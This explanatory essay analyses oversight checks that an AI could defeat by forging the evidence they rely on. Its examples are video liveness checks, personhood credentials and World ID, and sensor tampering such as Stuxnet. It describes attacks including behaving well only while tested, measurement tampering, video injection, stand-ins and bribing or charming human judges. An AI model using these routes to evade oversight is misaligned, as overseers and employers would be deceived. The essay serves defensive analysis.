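# AI oversight that relies on evidence the AI can forge

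## What makes a check circular?

AI oversight means watching what AI systems do and stepping in when they do something harmful or wrong. It includes routine quality control and the harder task of catching an AI system that behaves dangerously or deceives the people in charge of it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers seldom see what they care about directly, so they rely on evidence such as a test result, a log, a sensor reading or a person's rating of an answer. Websites and employers that try to tell AI systems from people also rely on evidence. All of them have a problem if the AI can produce that evidence itself.

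A company that hires remotely might have a recruiter video-call each applicant, partly to make sure that the applicant is a person. Some new hires never meet anyone from the firm face to face. TechRadar's *Do you really know who is on your payroll?*, an opinion piece by Clive Summerfield from August 2026, puts the share of fully remote companies at one in five worldwide. Vendors now sell identity checks for such calls. Hale (2026), in *Zoom can now tell you for sure that the person you're speaking*, reported on one for Zoom from World, a company of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. It is meant to rule out deepfakes, which are AI-made video or audio showing people doing or saying things they never did. Despite the headline's "for sure", how sure anyone can be depends on some arithmetic. The simplest version of the check, in which the recruiter just looks and listens, is enough to show this.

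The recruiter is the *verifier*, the person, program or institution that decides from evidence whether to accept something. The evidence reaches her through an *evidence channel*, the route from a fact in the world to the verifier. Here it runs from a face through a lens, the applicant's laptop, the video software and the network to the recruiter's screen and eyes. An applicant that is really an AI is a *forger* if it can produce the evidence that the verifier expects from an acceptable party, in this case a moving face and a voice that answers sensibly. A check is *circular* if the party it should catch can produce the evidence at will. The recruiter accepts the applicant as human because it looks human on video, but that is a good reason only if an AI applicant would look different, and she can't learn from the call whether it would.

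### What a pass is worth

Two probabilities fix the value of a pass: the chance that an acceptable applicant passes, and the *forging rate*, which is the chance that an unacceptable one produces evidence that passes. Their quotient is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the party is acceptable divided by its probability if the party is not:

LR = P(pass | human) / P(pass | AI)

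By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing applicant is human equal the odds before the check multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 10% of them are AI, and 98% of humans pass the check. The odds of human to AI start at 9 to 1. Of the 900 humans, 882 pass regardless of what the AI applicants do, so the odds among those who pass depend on the forging rate.

| Forging rate | Likelihood ratio | AI among those who pass | Share of AI |
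|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 1 of 883 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.96 | 50 of 932 | 5.4% |
| 98% | 1 | 98 of 980 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the recruiter would have been better off skipping the calls, since the check turned away 18 real people to stop two AI applicants. If the AI applicants passed every time, the ratio would fall just below 1 and a pass would count very slightly against the applicant, because a few humans would fail the call and no AI would.

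The recruiter sees only the overall pass rate, which rises from 88% in the top row to 98% in the bottom row and looks like a sign of better applicants. If she still assumes an old forging rate of 1%, the check does more damage than one everyone knows is useless, because she will estimate the share of AI among her new colleagues at about 0.1% when it is really 10%, which is too low by a factor of almost 90.

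How large the likelihood ratio needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake does. If one AI let in does as much harm as 100 human hires do good, the firm should want odds better than 100 to 1 that anyone who passes is human. That takes a likelihood ratio above 11, so a forging rate under about 9%. Where mistakes do little harm, a much less reliable check is enough. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) gives an example from biology. Pollinators can benefit from continuing to visit a type of flower even when mimics without pollen far outnumber the real ones, as long as a wasted visit does them little harm. If the mimics are carnivorous, a few of them may be enough to make the visits too risky.

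### Fallis and the striped snakes

The philosopher Don Fallis applied the same ratio to recordings in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He used Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal R carries the information that S is the case if R is more probable when S is the case than when it is not, or P(R|S) > P(R|not-S). The larger P(R|S) / P(R|not-S) is, the more information R carries. If R is "passes the call" and S is "is human", this ratio is the likelihood ratio in the table.

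He compares deepfakes to mimicry among snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright stripes, and some harmless species have nearly the same stripes. The more of the harmless snakes in a forest have these stripes, the less a predator can infer about venom from seeing them, even though coral snakes haven't changed. Deepfakes similarly raise the probability that a recording of an event exists when the event never took place, so even a genuine recording carries less information than it used to. Atencia-Linares and Artiga suppose that a video of a politician committing a crime once had a 0.9 probability of being true and now has 0.5. The odds have fallen from 9 to 1 to even, so if nothing else about politicians has changed, the video's likelihood ratio is a ninth of what it was.

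Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept the measure but don't share the alarm. They argue that signals in nature survive a good deal of cheating because certain mechanisms keep most senders honest. Sender and receiver may share an interest, the sender's body may limit what it can fake, faking may take too much effort or risk, or others may punish cheats. They find all of these mechanisms in photography as well. Their argument is fairly persuasive about photographs in general, but it carries over badly to screening. Most people who post holiday pictures want them to look like the holiday, whereas a verifier screens applicants because some of them may not share its interests. Part of the argument also rested on how much skill, time and source footage a convincing deepfake took in 2022, and that support weakens as deepfakes become easier to make.

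### Fallible checks and circular ones

All checks make mistakes, but a circular check makes more of them as the forger becomes more capable. A merely *fallible* check can still be a good one because its error rate is stable. A pregnancy test that misses one case in a hundred this year will miss about one in a hundred next year, so a clinic can measure that rate once and plan around it. A recruiter's video call to screen out AI applicants could have the same error rate when it is measured, but that rate describes only the AI applicants of that day. It rises as face and voice generation improves, and the recruiter gets no warning. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine a much more capable forger and ask whether forgeries would succeed much more often. If not, the check is merely fallible. Many checks fall in between, and a check can shift from one kind to the other without anyone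 changing it.

Fallis told Northeastern Global News that deepfakes and the tools that detect them are in an "arms race". A detector looks for a flaw that separates fake from real, and it stops working once fakes no longer have that flaw. In *Deepest Fakes* (2026), the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Sean Sullivan and the philosopher Eli Alshanetsky object to proposals for courts on this ground. They ask what courts should do about fakes that cost nothing to make and match authentic media in every respect, since experts who look for flaws can't identify them.

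Any witness can lie, so courts have long let the other side attack testimony, and they also look at the circumstances around it. Diamantis and colleagues expect the same approach to work for video. It probably does where two parties have opposed interests and there is plenty of context that neither of them wrote. A recruiter with only half an hour and a CV from the same applicant has much less evidence to check against.

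Evidence might lose its value only once forgeries are in circulation, or as soon as somebody could make them. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, gives an argument for each view. If a currency were very easy to counterfeit, the look of a banknote would be weak evidence that it was genuine, even if no counterfeits happened to exist. This suggests that the mere possibility of forgery is enough. But anyone can lie, and people still learn things from each other all the time, which suggests that it isn't. Harris takes a position between the two, on which the loss of value depends on how likely fakes are to exist in the environment in question.

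The likelihood ratio supports Harris's view, since the rate at which an AI forges evidence depends on its willingness as well as its skill. If an AI could fake a face but never has a reason to, the check still works. This is less reassuring in oversight, because the system the overseer worries about is by assumption one with a reason to pass, so if it can forge the evidence, it probably will.

### Alston's goldfinch

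The recruiter could estimate her forging rate by counting how many of the applicants she accepted turned out to be AI, but only if the firm can check them by some means other than video calls. The staff work from home, and if managers see them only on video, any AI that got past the recruiter will get past the managers too. The firm will then count almost no AI among its staff, whatever the forging rate is.

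Philosophers know this pattern from the work of William Alston. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* calls an argument *epistemically circular* if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. Alston (1986), *Epistemic Circularity*, gives the example of someone who sees a goldfinch outside a kitchen window and believes it is there. Another person can go and look, but that relies on eyesight to check eyesight, and so does taking a photograph, since someone has to look at it. One could collect many such beliefs, find that 97% of them were true, and conclude that the senses are reliable. The conclusion is not among the premises, so this is not the ordinary fallacy of assuming what one sets out to prove, but nobody could accept the premises without already trusting the senses in practice.

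Alston held that such an argument can justify its conclusion, provided that a belief from the senses is justified whenever there is no overriding reason against it. But the argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source, because that person won't grant the premises. A later reply, *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, builds on Alston's own doubts and argues that his position has greater drawbacks than he thought.

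The video call differs from the goldfinch in two ways. First, nobody suspects the goldfinch of wanting to deceive, but capable forgers of video are known to exist, and in Alston's account that is the kind of overriding reason that removes default trust. The recruiter is therefore in the position of his doubter, and more video will not rationally convince her. The second difference is more encouraging. Video is not what Alston calls a *basic* source, one whose reliability nobody can argue for without drawing on it. Perception is basic in this sense, but a firm can check video without relying on more video, by inviting a sample of its new hires to the office and seeing who comes.

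### Where a forger can attack

An evidence channel has a beginning, a middle and an end, and a forger can work on any of them.

At the beginning of a check, the AI can change the thing being measured for only as long as someone is measuring it. For example, an AI job applicant could hire a person to appear on a half-hour video call, then do the job itself. The video would be authentic. Similarly, an AI under test can behave well during the test and differently later. This requires *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that a test is going on.

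The AI can change the record on its way to the overseer. If it sends a made-up face directly to the laptop, bypassing the camera, security engineers call this an *injection attack*. AI safety researchers use the term *measurement tampering* when a system makes several measurements show a good outcome that did not happen.

Someone judges the evidence at the end, and a forger can influence that judge. For example, it can charm, hurry or bribe a recruiter, or learn which answers she likes.

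Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treat human oversight as an IT system that someone will attack, and they map its data flows. In their diagram, the AI system sends its operating data to the oversight staff, who pass it to a support program that sends back advice. The raw data and the advice are not independent sources, because both originate with the AI. Reports from the AI's users are more valuable for reaching the staff by a separate route. To list threats, Ditz and colleagues use STRIDE, a standard scheme whose categories include spoofing (posing as someone else) and tampering. They add threats to people, such as bribery and coercion, that security work tends to neglect. They mostly have criminals and hostile governments in mind as attackers. They allow that a powerful AI agent could itself try to evade oversight after an attacker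 has compromised it, and the data flows would be the same in that case.

A forger picks the attack most likely to work, so the forging rate for the whole check is at least as high as that attack's success rate. Securing one part of the channel therefore helps little if another part is still easy to attack. Suppose that a tamper-proof camera cuts the success rate of injected video to 1%, while a hired stand-in works 60% of the time. The forging rate is then at least 60%, even with the camera.

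### Four tools

A few techniques from computer security come up again and again in proposals to fix this. Each of them guarantees something quite narrow.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length number that a public formula computes from a file, whether the file is a one-line note or a year of logs. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. For the hash functions in serious use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A verifier who stored the hash of a log on Monday can tell on Friday whether anyone has altered the log since, but not whether the log was already false on Monday.

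A *digital signature* ties a file to whoever holds a certain key. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signature is computed from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that it matches the file. There is no known feasible way to make a valid signature without the private key, but no one has proved that none exists. The security rests on mathematical problems with no known fast solution. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed this exact file. It does not show that the contents are true, and an AI system that can use the key can sign any file.

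*Attestation* is a signed statement by hardware or software about what it is or what it ran. Typically, a manufacturer builds a private key into a chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the programs that load and signs the hashes with this key. A remote verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with a list of approved programs. Attestation could show that a real camera of a known model recorded a video and that nobody edited it afterwards, but the camera could still have been pointing at a screen.

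In *challenge and response*, the verifier sends an unpredictable request and checks whether the reply fits it. In cryptography, the request is usually a fresh random number that the other party has to sign. Replaying an old reply fails because it was made for a different number, and preparing replies in advance would mean covering about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit numbers.

The recruiter can make a similar-looking check by asking the applicant, without warning, to turn sideways or pick up a pen. This is one kind of liveness check, a test that a live person is in front of the camera. It also defeats a prepared recording. But the reply to a random number depends on a secret, and getting better at faking faces does not help anyone guess it. The reply to "pick up a pen" depends only on skill at making video, which is improving. The liveness check therefore becomes circular once a forger can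 generate the scene fast enough, while the random-number check is at worst fallible as long as the secret holds.

Physical limits, like secrets, can keep a forging rate low. In an example that Atencia-Linares and Artiga take from field research, funnel-web spiders compete for webs by shaking them, and a spider outweighed by a tenth or more retreats. The shaking depends on body weight, so a light spider can do little to seem heavy. A scientist had to put extra weight on a spider's back to fake the signal. A verifier of AI systems needs some advantage of that sort over the forger: a secret the forger lacks, a physical limit it cannot get around, a claim that anyone can check no matter who made it, a view of its internals, a channel outside its control, an inspection it cannot foresee, or a signal that takes more resources to fake than it has.

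## Can a video check still show that someone is human?

Websites used to keep bots out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that only people could read. AI systems have since learned to solve them, and *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that a bot can also have a person solve one for a fraction of a cent. AI will probably learn to beat video checks too. The best checks still stop nearly all the fakes that laboratories try on them, so in late 2026 passing one is still some evidence that a person is human. But much of the value of that evidence depends on flaws in generated video, so it will weaken as the video improves.

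### From capture to decision

The recruiter who asks an applicant to pick up a pen is doing by hand what banks do with software. A remote liveness check usually has four steps:

1. The applicant's phone or laptop captures video of their face and sends it to a server.
2. The software may give a prompt, such as a request to turn the head. Some products flash colours on the screen instead, which a real face in front of it should reflect.
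3. A classifier, which is a program trained on genuine and fake faces, scores the video for signs of forgery. If there was a prompt, another program tests whether the response fits it.
4. The software combines the scores, compares the result with a threshold, and accepts or rejects the applicant.

Engineers call a check *active* if the user has to do something and *passive* if not. Firc, Drtil and colleagues built an active check, described in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026). The user holds still for two seconds and then performs a random series of actions, typically six, each with a time limit. Possible actions include smiling, leaning, and covering one eye with a hand.

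Many services also compare the face with the photo on an identity document. This helps establish who someone is but does little to show that they are human, because a good deepfake of the document's owner also matches the photo.

### In front of the camera or behind it

Holding a printed photo, a screen or a mask up to the camera is a *presentation attack*. The camera works normally but records a fake scene. The defence is to look for traces of the material in the video, such as the flatness of paper or the glare of a screen.

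An injection attack leaves no such traces, because no camera filmed a mask or a screen. The defender has to check whether the camera is physical, whether someone has altered the app, and whether the data changed on the way to the server. Software that performed these checks perfectly would still accept video of a mask filmed by a real camera. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* treats deepfake detection as another separate task, because it examines the video's content rather than its route.

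Several groups look for signs of injection beyond the video image itself. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a method for spotting software that poses as a camera. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) uses a phone's motion sensors, because a handheld phone moves a little and an injected video may come with sensor data that is too still or doesn't match the video. A forger that already controls the device could fake the sensor data too, but making the motion fit the video takes extra work.

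### How laboratories score a check

The international standard for testing against presentation attacks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. It uses two error rates with clumsy names. The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine, and the *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of real people it rejects. APCER is an estimate of the forging rate for the attacks that the laboratory tried, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is

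LR = (1 − BPCER) / APCER

Neither rate means much without the other, because software that rejected everybody would have a perfect APCER. Paravision, which makes liveness software, says that the test laboratory iBeta passes a product only if it accepts no attacks, but often lets it reject up to 15% of real people. Many vendors don't publish how many real people their software rejects.

CEN (2024), the European standards body, published a specification for detecting injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. It covers tests with attacks and with legitimate users. It leaves out presentation attacks and the evaluation of cryptographic hardware, and so does the 2026 edition, according to SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). A certificate for one kind of attack therefore doesn't cover the other, and a buyer needs both.

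The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 commercial systems against presentation attacks in 2025. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems, Paravision's, and three of the six active systems kept accepted attacks within the department's limit. Identy.io's active system accepted no attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics' biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* describes a laboratory test of one vendor's software against injection attacks, which BixeLab ran between May and August 2025. The attacks included still images, recorded and deepfake videos, and live streams. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* describes 40 days of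 independent testing of iProov's own product.

| System | Attacks tried | Attacks accepted | Real people rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | Presentation | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | About 59 |
| Idemia, active | Presentation | 3.3% | 4.8% | About 29 |
| Identy.io, active | Presentation | 0% | About 6% | Undefined |
| Oz Forensics | Injection | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
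| iProov | Injection | 0% | 1.3% | Undefined |

These are some of the best results, and a product picked at random would probably do worse. The department published its results under aliases, so each vendor could decide whether to reveal itself after seeing how it had done. In Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance*, Chris Allgrove, who runs tests at Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, says of vendors' marketing claims that "every vendor has had 99.9 percent accuracy". Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), from a laboratory that works with the department, found that commercial systems did significantly worse in low light or when software took the picture automatically.

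### Zero successes in 600 attempts

Taken literally, a forging rate of zero would make the likelihood ratio infinite. Nobody should believe that, and a short calculation gives a more sensible figure. Suppose a laboratory makes 600 attempts and none succeeds. If the true forging rate is p and the attempts are independent, a clean result has probability (1 − p)^600. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005

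So the 95% upper bound on the forging rate is about 0.5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would turn up less than one time in 20. For a clean result, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If 98% of real people pass, the likelihood ratio is at least about 196, which is still excellent. With only 60 clean attempts, the bound would be 5% and the ratio might be as low as 20. The report on Oz Forensics doesn't give the number of attempts, so no bound can be calculated from it. For iProov's product, the number of attempts would be more useful than the number of days.

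The bound holds only for the kinds of attack the laboratory tried. If the 600 attempts included 100 of each of six kinds, the bound for any one kind is about 3%, and a forger can choose the kind most likely to succeed. The test gives no bound for a video generator released a month later. The attempts also have to be independent, and showing the same mask to the camera 100 times is closer to one trial than to 100.

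Retries also raise a forger's chance of success. If each try has a 0.5% chance of passing, a forger has a 39% chance of getting in within 100 tries and is almost certain to get in within 1,000. An AI system can keep trying without tiring, so a good check needs a limit on attempts that the forger can't reset by opening a new account.

### Prompts against live video

Random prompts work very well against recordings. If the software prompts for six different actions out of ten, there are 151,200 possible sequences, and a video made in advance shows only one of them. A program that generates video live doesn't need the sequence in advance, because it receives the prompt when a person would.

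Even a few years ago, random prompts did little to protect some services. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, used their LiveBugger framework to test the services of six commercial vendors, making every fake from a single photo of the person being impersonated. Asking for random spoken digits or head movements added only marginal security, and on one service that asked for head movements, up to 80% of the fakes passed every stage. Poor engineering was partly to blame. One vendor advertised a check that the speaker's lips matched the digits, but a video with no lip movement could pass.

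The same study also found that one vendor's service for still photos passed 78% of fakes made with the best method but only 68% of genuine pictures. A pass was therefore weak evidence that a picture was fake, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.87 for genuine over fake. The genuine pictures came from social media, and real customers who follow the app's instructions may pass more often, but the service still could not have been adding much. The vendors confirmed the findings, but the test is more than four years old, so it is weak evidence about what they sell today.

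Firc and colleagues ran a newer test with real-time face swaps, in which software replaces a person's face with someone else's during a video call. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 72 of them attacks. The researchers measured the probability that a detector would rate a randomly chosen fake session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. The figure was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 during the prompted actions, although the detector had not been trained on either of the two face-swap programs in the test.

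So prompts still help, but for a different reason than they do against recordings. An unusual pose causes the generator to make errors, which the detector picks up. That advantage can disappear one gesture at a time. Covering part of the face is supposed to be hard for a face swap to handle, but against one of the two programs, detection was worse when users did this (0.840) than when they held still (0.910). That program had a feature turned on that keeps hands visible in front of the face. This may well explain the result, though Firc and colleagues did not test the program with the feature off.

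The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, so a genuine session was 32 times as likely to be accepted as an attack (a likelihood ratio of 32). With so few sessions, the true forging rate could be as high as about 8.5% (the 95% upper bound), even assuming the sessions were independent. At that rate the ratio would be about 10, just short of the 11 the recruiter needed if letting in one AI did as much harm as hiring 100 humans did good.

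Delay is another clue. Genuine sessions took a median of 3.1 seconds to satisfy the software, while sessions using the two face-swap programs took 3.6 and 4.0 seconds. The difference includes the time needed to generate and transmit the fake video, so faster hardware should reduce it. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) proposes a subtler check, which estimates where on the screen the face in the video is looking. The verifier knows what the screen is showing and can test whether the gaze makes sense. A forger may not realise that gaze is being tested, but once it does, it can learn to generate a plausible gaze too.

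Most of this research is about impersonation, and a living person was behind every attack in the study by Firc and colleagues. This is the right test for a bank that wants to know whether a customer is who they claim to be. The recruiter wants to know whether the applicant is human, and all six volunteers were, whichever face they showed. An AI applicant with no person behind it has to understand the prompt and generate the movement as well as the face. That may be harder for now, but results on face swaps can't show whether it is.

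### What device attestation adds

If the service also requires attestation from the applicant's phone, a forger needs a real phone running an unaltered app, no matter how good its fake faces are. This makes injecting video much harder.

The verifier has to assume that the manufacturer kept its keys safe, that nobody has extracted the key from this phone, and that the software reporting on the phone's state is intact. Even then, a forger who is shut out of the app can hold a screen up to the camera, and the defence is again a classifier that checks for glare. Cameras that sign their own pictures can be fooled in the same way. Attestation is therefore most useful when combined with strong detection of these presentation attacks.

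The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current rules for services that verify identity for federal agencies, take roughly this approach. A service that checks faces remotely must accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks in tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3. If 95% of real people pass, the likelihood ratio is at least 13.6, which would be just enough for the recruiter. The service must also look for signs that the video comes from something other than a genuine sensor, such as a virtual camera. The guidelines only recommend attestation. Staff who run video sessions must give random cues, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face.

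NIST sets no numerical limit for injection attacks. It says all remote identity checks are vulnerable to them in some way, and it does not consider live capture and liveness detection sufficient in every case. That seems right, and it's a good reason not to rely on a video check alone for anything important.

### Credentials instead of faces

Victor Mendez of the identity company Verifyo, quoted in Biometric Update, is among those who would stop checking faces altogether. He wants the verifier to check a signature from a trusted issuer instead, so that the quality of a deepfake makes no difference. His company may benefit from such a change, but the argument does not depend on that.

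Adler and colleagues worked out a version, the *personhood credential*, for telling people from AI systems. It certifies that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. An issuer, perhaps a government office, first checks that the applicant is a person and has not already received a credential from it. To complete enrolment in a typical design, the applicant's phone creates a secret key and the issuer signs a value tied to that key.

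When a website later asks for proof, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the website that the phone holds a validly signed key without revealing which one. The phone also computes a pseudonym from the key and the website's name:

pseudonym = F(secret key, name of website)

F is a function that nobody knows how to run backwards. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given website, so they can't sign up twice or return under a new name after a ban. On another website they get a different pseudonym, and nobody can link the two, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records. If there are five issuers, a person could hold five credentials. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power.

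They describe these credentials as "not forgeable by AI systems". The claim depends on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and in 2024 it could do neither. If both limits still hold, a better video generator wouldn't help an AI forge a credential, but the AI wouldn't need to forge one if it could get hold of a real one.

### Stolen, rented and falsely issued credentials

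Enrolment is an obvious weak point. Adler and colleagues don't insist that people enrol in person, and they suggest that a passport could serve as evidence that its holder once appeared at an office. If the issuer then checks the passport over the internet with a selfie, enrolment depends on a video check again, and a forger that can beat the check gets a cryptographically valid credential. Reading the passport's signed chip would show that the passport is genuine, but not that its owner is holding it.

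A person can also enrol honestly and then sell or lend the credential, or lose it to a thief. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI systems, if websites don't limit how often a credential can be used. They propose setting such limits and making people re-authenticate regularly, for example by showing that they still have the passport. The limits work against fraud that needs many accounts. If renting a credential costs $500, a thousand fake accounts on a forum that allows one account per person cost $500,000, whereas someone who has fooled the forum once with a video generator can do it again for almost nothing.

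This helps the recruiter much less. An AI applicant needs only one credential per job, and $500 is a small expense for a job that pays $5,000 a month. The limit does stop it from taking a hundred jobs with the same credential, provided that the employers share a system that counts them. Adler and colleagues even list vouching for an AI assistant as a benefit of having a credential. A credential may therefore show that a person is behind an account without showing that the applicant on the call is human, which is what the recruiter wants to know.

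A dishonest or hacked issuer is the most serious case, because it can sign any number of false credentials and every one will pass the cryptographic check. Suppose an issuer has ten million honest credentials and someone adds 10,000 false ones. Only 0.1% of the credentials are false, but if all the false ones are used to join a forum with 40,000 genuine members, they make up a fifth of its membership. Privacy protections make such fraud harder to trace, because they prevent anyone from following a credential from one website to the next. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, which would at least show whether an issuer had handed out more credentials than it had enrolled people. Websites can also stop accepting credentials from an issuer they no longer trust, but then its honest customers lose access too.

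So the claim that better AI does not defeat these credentials is true of the signature but only partly true of the system. The forging rate depends mainly on how much it costs to rent or steal a credential or to bribe someone, and better video generation alone does not lower those costs. This makes the check fallible rather than circular, which is an improvement. But a more capable AI earns more with each credential, so it can pay more for one. It may also get better at persuading people to hand theirs over, for instance by inventing a sympathetic persona.

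### World ID

The best-known system of this kind is World ID. Its main device is the Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a human who has not enrolled before. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reported in October that the app had become available in more than 150 countries, but that the "Proof of Human" credential still required a visit to an Orb. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the company has also moved into banking, with tools that combine liveness checks, credentials and verification of AI agents.

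World's product for Zoom calls became generally available to business customers on October 18, 2026. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that the company offers to put Orbs in its clients' offices. This would suit the recruiter well, mainly because an employee who had been scanned once would not have to come in again whenever someone had doubts. The scan isn't needed to show that a new hire is human, since a receptionist could confirm that when the new hire comes in to use the Orb. The credential must still be linked to whoever is speaking on a given call, and if that is done by comparing faces over video, it is open to the attacks described above.

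The list of early partners is a weak endorsement. It includes Pantera Capital and Bain Capital, and Torpey notes that Pantera and Bain's crypto arm had bought World's digital currency. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that such tokens complicate the relationship between an issuer and the people who hold its credentials.

### Privacy and exclusion

Many people don't want a company to photograph their irises, which they can't change after a leak. Several governments restricted World, then called Worldcoin, saying its data collection broke local law, though some later lifted the restrictions. Defenders of personhood credentials can reply that biometrics are optional. An issuer could rely on tax numbers instead, and the zero-knowledge proofs keep websites from learning who anyone is. McConvey (2026), in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*, describes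 World's free tools for such proofs as a way to simplify tasks such as age checks. But the proofs protect people when they use a credential and don't limit what the issuer collects at enrolment, so people still have to trust the issuer or its auditors.

Adler and colleagues worry that credentials could threaten free expression. People may keep quiet if they merely suspect that someone can trace their posts, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, whose words would then count for less. They propose having several issuers and keeping credentials voluntary where possible. They also argue that the alternative may be worse, since websites overrun by AI accounts might demand full legal identification from everyone. This argument is fair for anonymous forums but weaker for job applications, where the employer will learn the applicant's name anyway.

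Both approaches exclude some people. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that around 850 million people have no official identity document, so credentials based on such documents would leave them out. Video checks exclude people less visibly, by rejecting genuine videos. When Li and colleagues submitted genuine videos to one vendor's service, it passed 78% of those showing women and 41% of those showing men. Today's better systems reject far fewer people, but a 5% rejection rate would still turn away 50,000 out of a million.

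NIST recommends *trusted referees*, trained staff who may accept other kinds of evidence, for people who can't get through the usual process, including people with disabilities, older people and people without a home. But an AI applicant that fails the automated check can ask for a referee too. NIST lets referees work either on site or by video. A referee who meets the applicant on site can be sure that there is a person in the room, but one on a video call is in much the same position as the recruiter, though with better training and equipment.

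## Can cameras and sensors be trusted when an AI can feed them?

The operators of a chemical plant are in much the same position as the recruiter, because they seldom look at the machinery itself. Sensors measure pressure and speed, and a computer called a *controller* collects the readings and adjusts valves and motors. The operators watch numbers on a screen, so anything that can write those numbers can make the plant look healthy when it isn't.

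AI systems are starting to be able to feed the cameras and sensors used to oversee them. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, review AI agents that control robots and laboratory equipment. They note that in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a standard software layer through which agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable device. They found that the evidence that agents can act on more things is stronger than the evidence that anyone can independently verify what the agents did.

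### Twenty-one seconds at Natanz

The best-known case of measurement tampering is Stuxnet, malicious software without AI that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s. The plant spun uranium gas in thousands of fragile centrifuges that excess pressure could break. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the code. An early version of Stuxnet infected controllers that each ran the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges. The software recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then closed valves to raise the pressure and played the recording back in a loop. The recording went to the control-room screens, the automatic alarms, and the controller's original program, which kept issuing commands that no longer reached the valves.

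Langner says a later version of Stuxnet, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, did not use this replay, though many accounts say it did. That version instead suspended the program that refreshed the speed readings, so the last normal values stayed in the controller's memory. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so the frozen readings looked right. The attack slowed at least 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then sped them up again. The staff might have heard the change, but they would have had to take off their ear protection.

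A reading that never changes is trivial to forge. Pressure varies more, so the attackers had to record it, but 21 seconds of data was enough. An AI that could predict every sensor's readings would not need a recording. One defence is to make the real readings depend on something the forger can't predict.

### A secret in the commands

Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, developed a defence against forged sensor readings in industrial control. It is a form of challenge and response in which the controller challenges the plant itself by adding a little secret noise to its commands. The plant reacts to the noise, and genuine readings show the reaction.

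Let x(t) be the pressure at time t, measured as a deviation from its target. In the simplest model,

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b(u(t) + e(t)) + w(t+1)

Here, a is the share of the deviation that carries over to the next step, u(t) is the ordinary command to the valve, b is how strongly the valve affects the pressure, and w is random disturbance that nobody controls. The watermark e(t) is a secret random number that the controller generates anew at each step. The forger may know everything else, including a, b, the rule that produces u, and how large e tends to be.

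Without the watermark, an attacker who controls the sensor could forge readings that no test could distinguish from a real plant's. The attacker knows which readings the sensor has reported and how the controller responds to them, and so can work out every command. The attacker can then simulate a plant that receives these commands, add made-up disturbances of the right size, and report the result.

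With the watermark, the controller takes the reported readings z(t) and runs two tests on them over a long period of T steps:

1. The average of [z(t+1) − a z(t) − b u(t) − b e(t)]² should equal σ_w², the variance of the disturbance.
2. The average of [z(t+1) − a z(t) − b u(t)]² should equal b²σ_e² + σ_w², where σ_e² is the variance of the watermark.

The first test subtracts the watermark and checks that only natural disturbance remains. The second leaves it in and checks that the watermark and disturbance together match the expected total.

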